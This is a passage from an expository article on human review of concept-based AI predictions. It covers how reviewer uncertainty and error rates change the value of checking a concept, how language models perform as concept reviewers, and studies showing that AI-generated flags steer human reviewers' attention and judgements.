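A reviewer may know that she can't see a concept clearly. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let the reviewer enter a probability instead of a 0 or a 1. They simulated different levels of doubt on chest x-rays and on a task of adding handwritten digits. Models trained only on labels that expressed no doubt benefited much less from uncertain answers, even when the doubt was mild. Training on uncertain concept labels made the models better at using such answers, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

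Part of the problem is that the reviewer's probability overwrites the detector's. Suppose glare hides the vessels in the second lesion, so the reviewer enters 0.5. The output falls from 0.906 to 0.704, although she has added no information. The system should instead combine her judgement with the detector's.

Confidence is harder to use when people express it in words rather than numbers. The annotators of the bird photographs marked their answer to each question as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". If someone answers "brown wing, probably", the system needs a rule for how much probability to move from brown, and to which other colours. Collins and colleagues point out that the choice of rule affects the model's accuracy.

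### Gain when the reviewer can be wrong

The gain formula assumes that a check reveals the truth. Suppose instead that the reviewer is right with probability r, whether or not the concept is present. She then reports the concept as present with probability

s = q · r + (1 − q)(1 − r)

If she reports it present, Bayes' rule changes the concept's probability from q to q · r / s. If she reports it absent, the new probability is q(1 − r) / (1 − s). The averaged output is a straight line in this probability, so its variance over her two possible reports is

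Gain(k, r) = q(1 − q)(a − b)² · (2r − 1)² · q(1 − q) / [s(1 − s)]

a and b are still the outputs with the concept truly present and truly absent. The expression before the first dot is the ordinary gain, and the rest is a discount factor for the reviewer's unreliability, which equals 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flips a coin. The table applies the formula to the second lesion.

| Concept | q | r = 1 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 |
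|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | 0.50 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| Dots | 0.70 | 0.0060 | 0.0047 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 |
| Irregular vessels | 0.97 | 0.0054 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |

A few mistakes by the reviewer greatly reduce the value of checking a concept that the detector is nearly sure about. With a 95% accurate reviewer, checking for vessels loses two thirds of its gain, and with an 80% accurate reviewer it falls to last place in the ranking. If the 80% accurate reviewer reports no vessels, she is more likely to be wrong than the detector, so the probability of vessels falls only from 0.97 to 0.89, and the output only to 0.872. A system that set the probability to 0 instead would lower the output to 0.489.

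A lower-ranked concept can be better to ask about when people can see it more easily. Suppose the photograph is slightly blurred, so the reviewer is right about tiny dots only 70% of the time but right about pigmentation and vessels 95% of the time. The gains are then 0.0018 for vessels, 0.0010 for pigmentation and 0.0008 for dots, so the dots drop from first place to last. Easily seen concepts are usually also quicker to check, which favors them further if the score accounts for time.

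The reviewer's reliability also determines whether a check can settle the case. Her report of dots can raise the output to the clinic's required 0.95 only if she is right about dots at least 91% of the time. If she is right 80% of the time, her report raises it only to 0.940. If the system treats her answer as certain, it calculates 0.957 instead and makes a diagnosis that doesn't meet the requirement.

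A team can estimate r for each concept by mixing cases with known answers into the review. Agreement between reviewers gives a rougher estimate. If the two researchers who labelled concepts for Bogani and colleagues were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, their rate of agreement implies that each was right about 95% of the time on birds and 85% on emails.

The formula assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Blur can cause errors in both, and a reviewer who sees the model's prediction first may repeat it, which adds no information. Asking for her answer before showing her the prediction avoids the second problem.

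Other researchers have included the reviewer's reliability in different ways. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add the supervisor's confidence to the usual scores for a concept's uncertainty and importance. The closest published relative of the formula above comes from Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*. In their simplest version, the value of asking a person about one factor is

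β² · (variance in the human answer that the AI's answers can't predict)

where β measures how strongly that unpredicted part affects the outcome. Noise in the human answers increases the variance but reduces β, so unreliable answers end up with a low value. A team can estimate both quantities from past cases without assuming a value for r.

This rule doesn't necessarily select the factors on which people and the AI disagree most. If a language model always scores a paper's clarity two points higher than people do, a team can correct the bias without asking anyone.

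Tan and colleagues tested the approach on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with reviews broken down into ten aspects such as novelty and clarity. Human judgements on only three aspects predicted the average review score almost as well as judgements on all ten, with a mean absolute error within 0.013 points of the error for all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much the AI and the humans disagreed, gave substantially worse predictions. The errors would probably be larger in practice, because a language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews instead of people answering questions, and those reviews also contained clues to the overall score.

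### Language models as reviewers

A language model costs far less than a person as a reviewer of concepts, but its corrections may help much less. Skirzyński and colleagues compared one with their simulated expert on the robot images. Although each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, the standard model recovered 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections with the expert and only 11% with the language model. With the language model and the true concept set, the standard model's accuracy fell slightly, from 84.5% to 83.9%, after at most one check per robot.

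The difference in benefit came from knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The expert identified them correctly 80% of the time, while the language model and the detector did no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers only about knees, the benefits swapped too.

If the language model averaged 80% accuracy across the seven true concepts but only 50% on knees, it would have averaged about 85% on the other six. It could therefore have been better than the expert on most concepts and still much less useful. In the formula, r = 0.5 makes the gain from checking knees zero, however uncertain or important the concept is, but this would not show if a single value of r were used for all concepts.

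Language models and concept detectors are likely to make mistakes on the same hard-to-see features. Before using a language model as a reviewer, a team should therefore test it on the concepts the detectors most often get wrong. A person should review the concepts the model also gets wrong.

### How flags steer attention

A reviewer may also draw conclusions about the concepts that have no flag, such as that the model is sure of them or that they don't matter. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm has access to all the facts of a case and shows a person a few of them. A sophisticated decision-maker knows the selection rule and draws conclusions from what the algorithm left out, while a naive one uses only the facts shown.

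One example has two unknown quantities. The small one is 0 or 1, and the large one is 0 or, say, 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one quantity. It shows the small one if their sum is odd and the large one if the sum is even.

A rule that works perfectly for a sophisticated person can work badly for a naive one. If the algorithm shows that the small quantity is 1, a sophisticated person knows that the sum is odd, so the large quantity must be 0. She can always work out both values this way. A naive person learns nothing about the hidden quantity and guesses its average. Her mean squared error is 10.25, whereas it would be 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the large quantity.

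Guo and Spiess recommend designing selection rules for naive readers, because such rules are easier to compute and don't depend on people inferring anything from what was selected. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, they compared showing the same features for every home with choosing up to ten features for each home. Choosing them separately cut the loss by more than half. It also did better than showing all 43 available features, because some true facts make a naive reader's estimate worse. The simulation involved no human participants, and the algorithm already had the true values, which a reviewer has to supply in concept review.

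Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied reviewers at their company, Anoki, which generates short video advertisements and uses AI judges to flag possible defects in each scene. Five employees reviewed 120 advertisements, containing 562 scenes, with the flags on screen. The judge that compares each scene with photographs of the product flagged 70% of the scenes. Later, two reviewers went through 60 of the same advertisements with the flags hidden.

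With flags, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes, while the two reviewers without flags marked 26% on average. One person reviewed these advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with flags and 19% without. The median review took 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without. The extra time alone didn't explain the difference, because reviewers without flags who took at least 4.1 minutes still marked only 35% of the scenes, compared with 65% for the majority with flags on the same advertisements.

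Flags also seemed to keep attention from fading. Without flags, the person who reviewed the advertisements both ways marked 25% of the scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. With flags, that person marked 61%, 50% and 59% in the same groups. This is an exploratory result from one person.

The study doesn't show how many of the additional marks were right, because nobody labelled its main set of scenes independently. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, but when other people labelled 120 different scenes without seeing its output, only 46% of its flags were correct. The gap could mean that reviewers trusted the judge too much, or that defects were more common in the main set. The judge flagged only 47% of the 120 scenes. If its hit rate and false-alarm rate were the same in both sets, about two thirds of the scenes in the main study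 had real defects, more than 80% of the flags were right, and the reviewers without flags missed most of the defects.

The review page also encouraged people to accept flags. Reviewers had to respond to every finding before they could submit, and accepting one filled in the answer for them. The flags were also worded as statements that something was wrong, whereas a concept flagged for its gain only needs checking. A neutral question such as "Are there dots?" should put less pressure on the reviewer to agree, although this study didn't test that.

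Problems without a flag were easy to miss. Among scenes that more than one person reviewed, only one reviewer marked the problem in 26 of the 29 scenes that the product judge had not flagged, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged scenes. This is another reason to add random spot checks without telling the reviewer which concepts were picked at random. Her answers would show how often the ranking misses errors, and she would have less reason to assume that everything else is correct.

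The video study compares flags with no flags, and Bogani's experiments compare concepts with no concepts. Neither shows whether the order of the concepts affects reviewers. A direct test would give one group the three concepts with the highest gain, another group three random concepts and a third group the full list, all with the same cases and time limit. It should use more than six concepts, let reviewers confirm as well as overturn predictions, and measure the accuracy of their answers as well as their final decisions.
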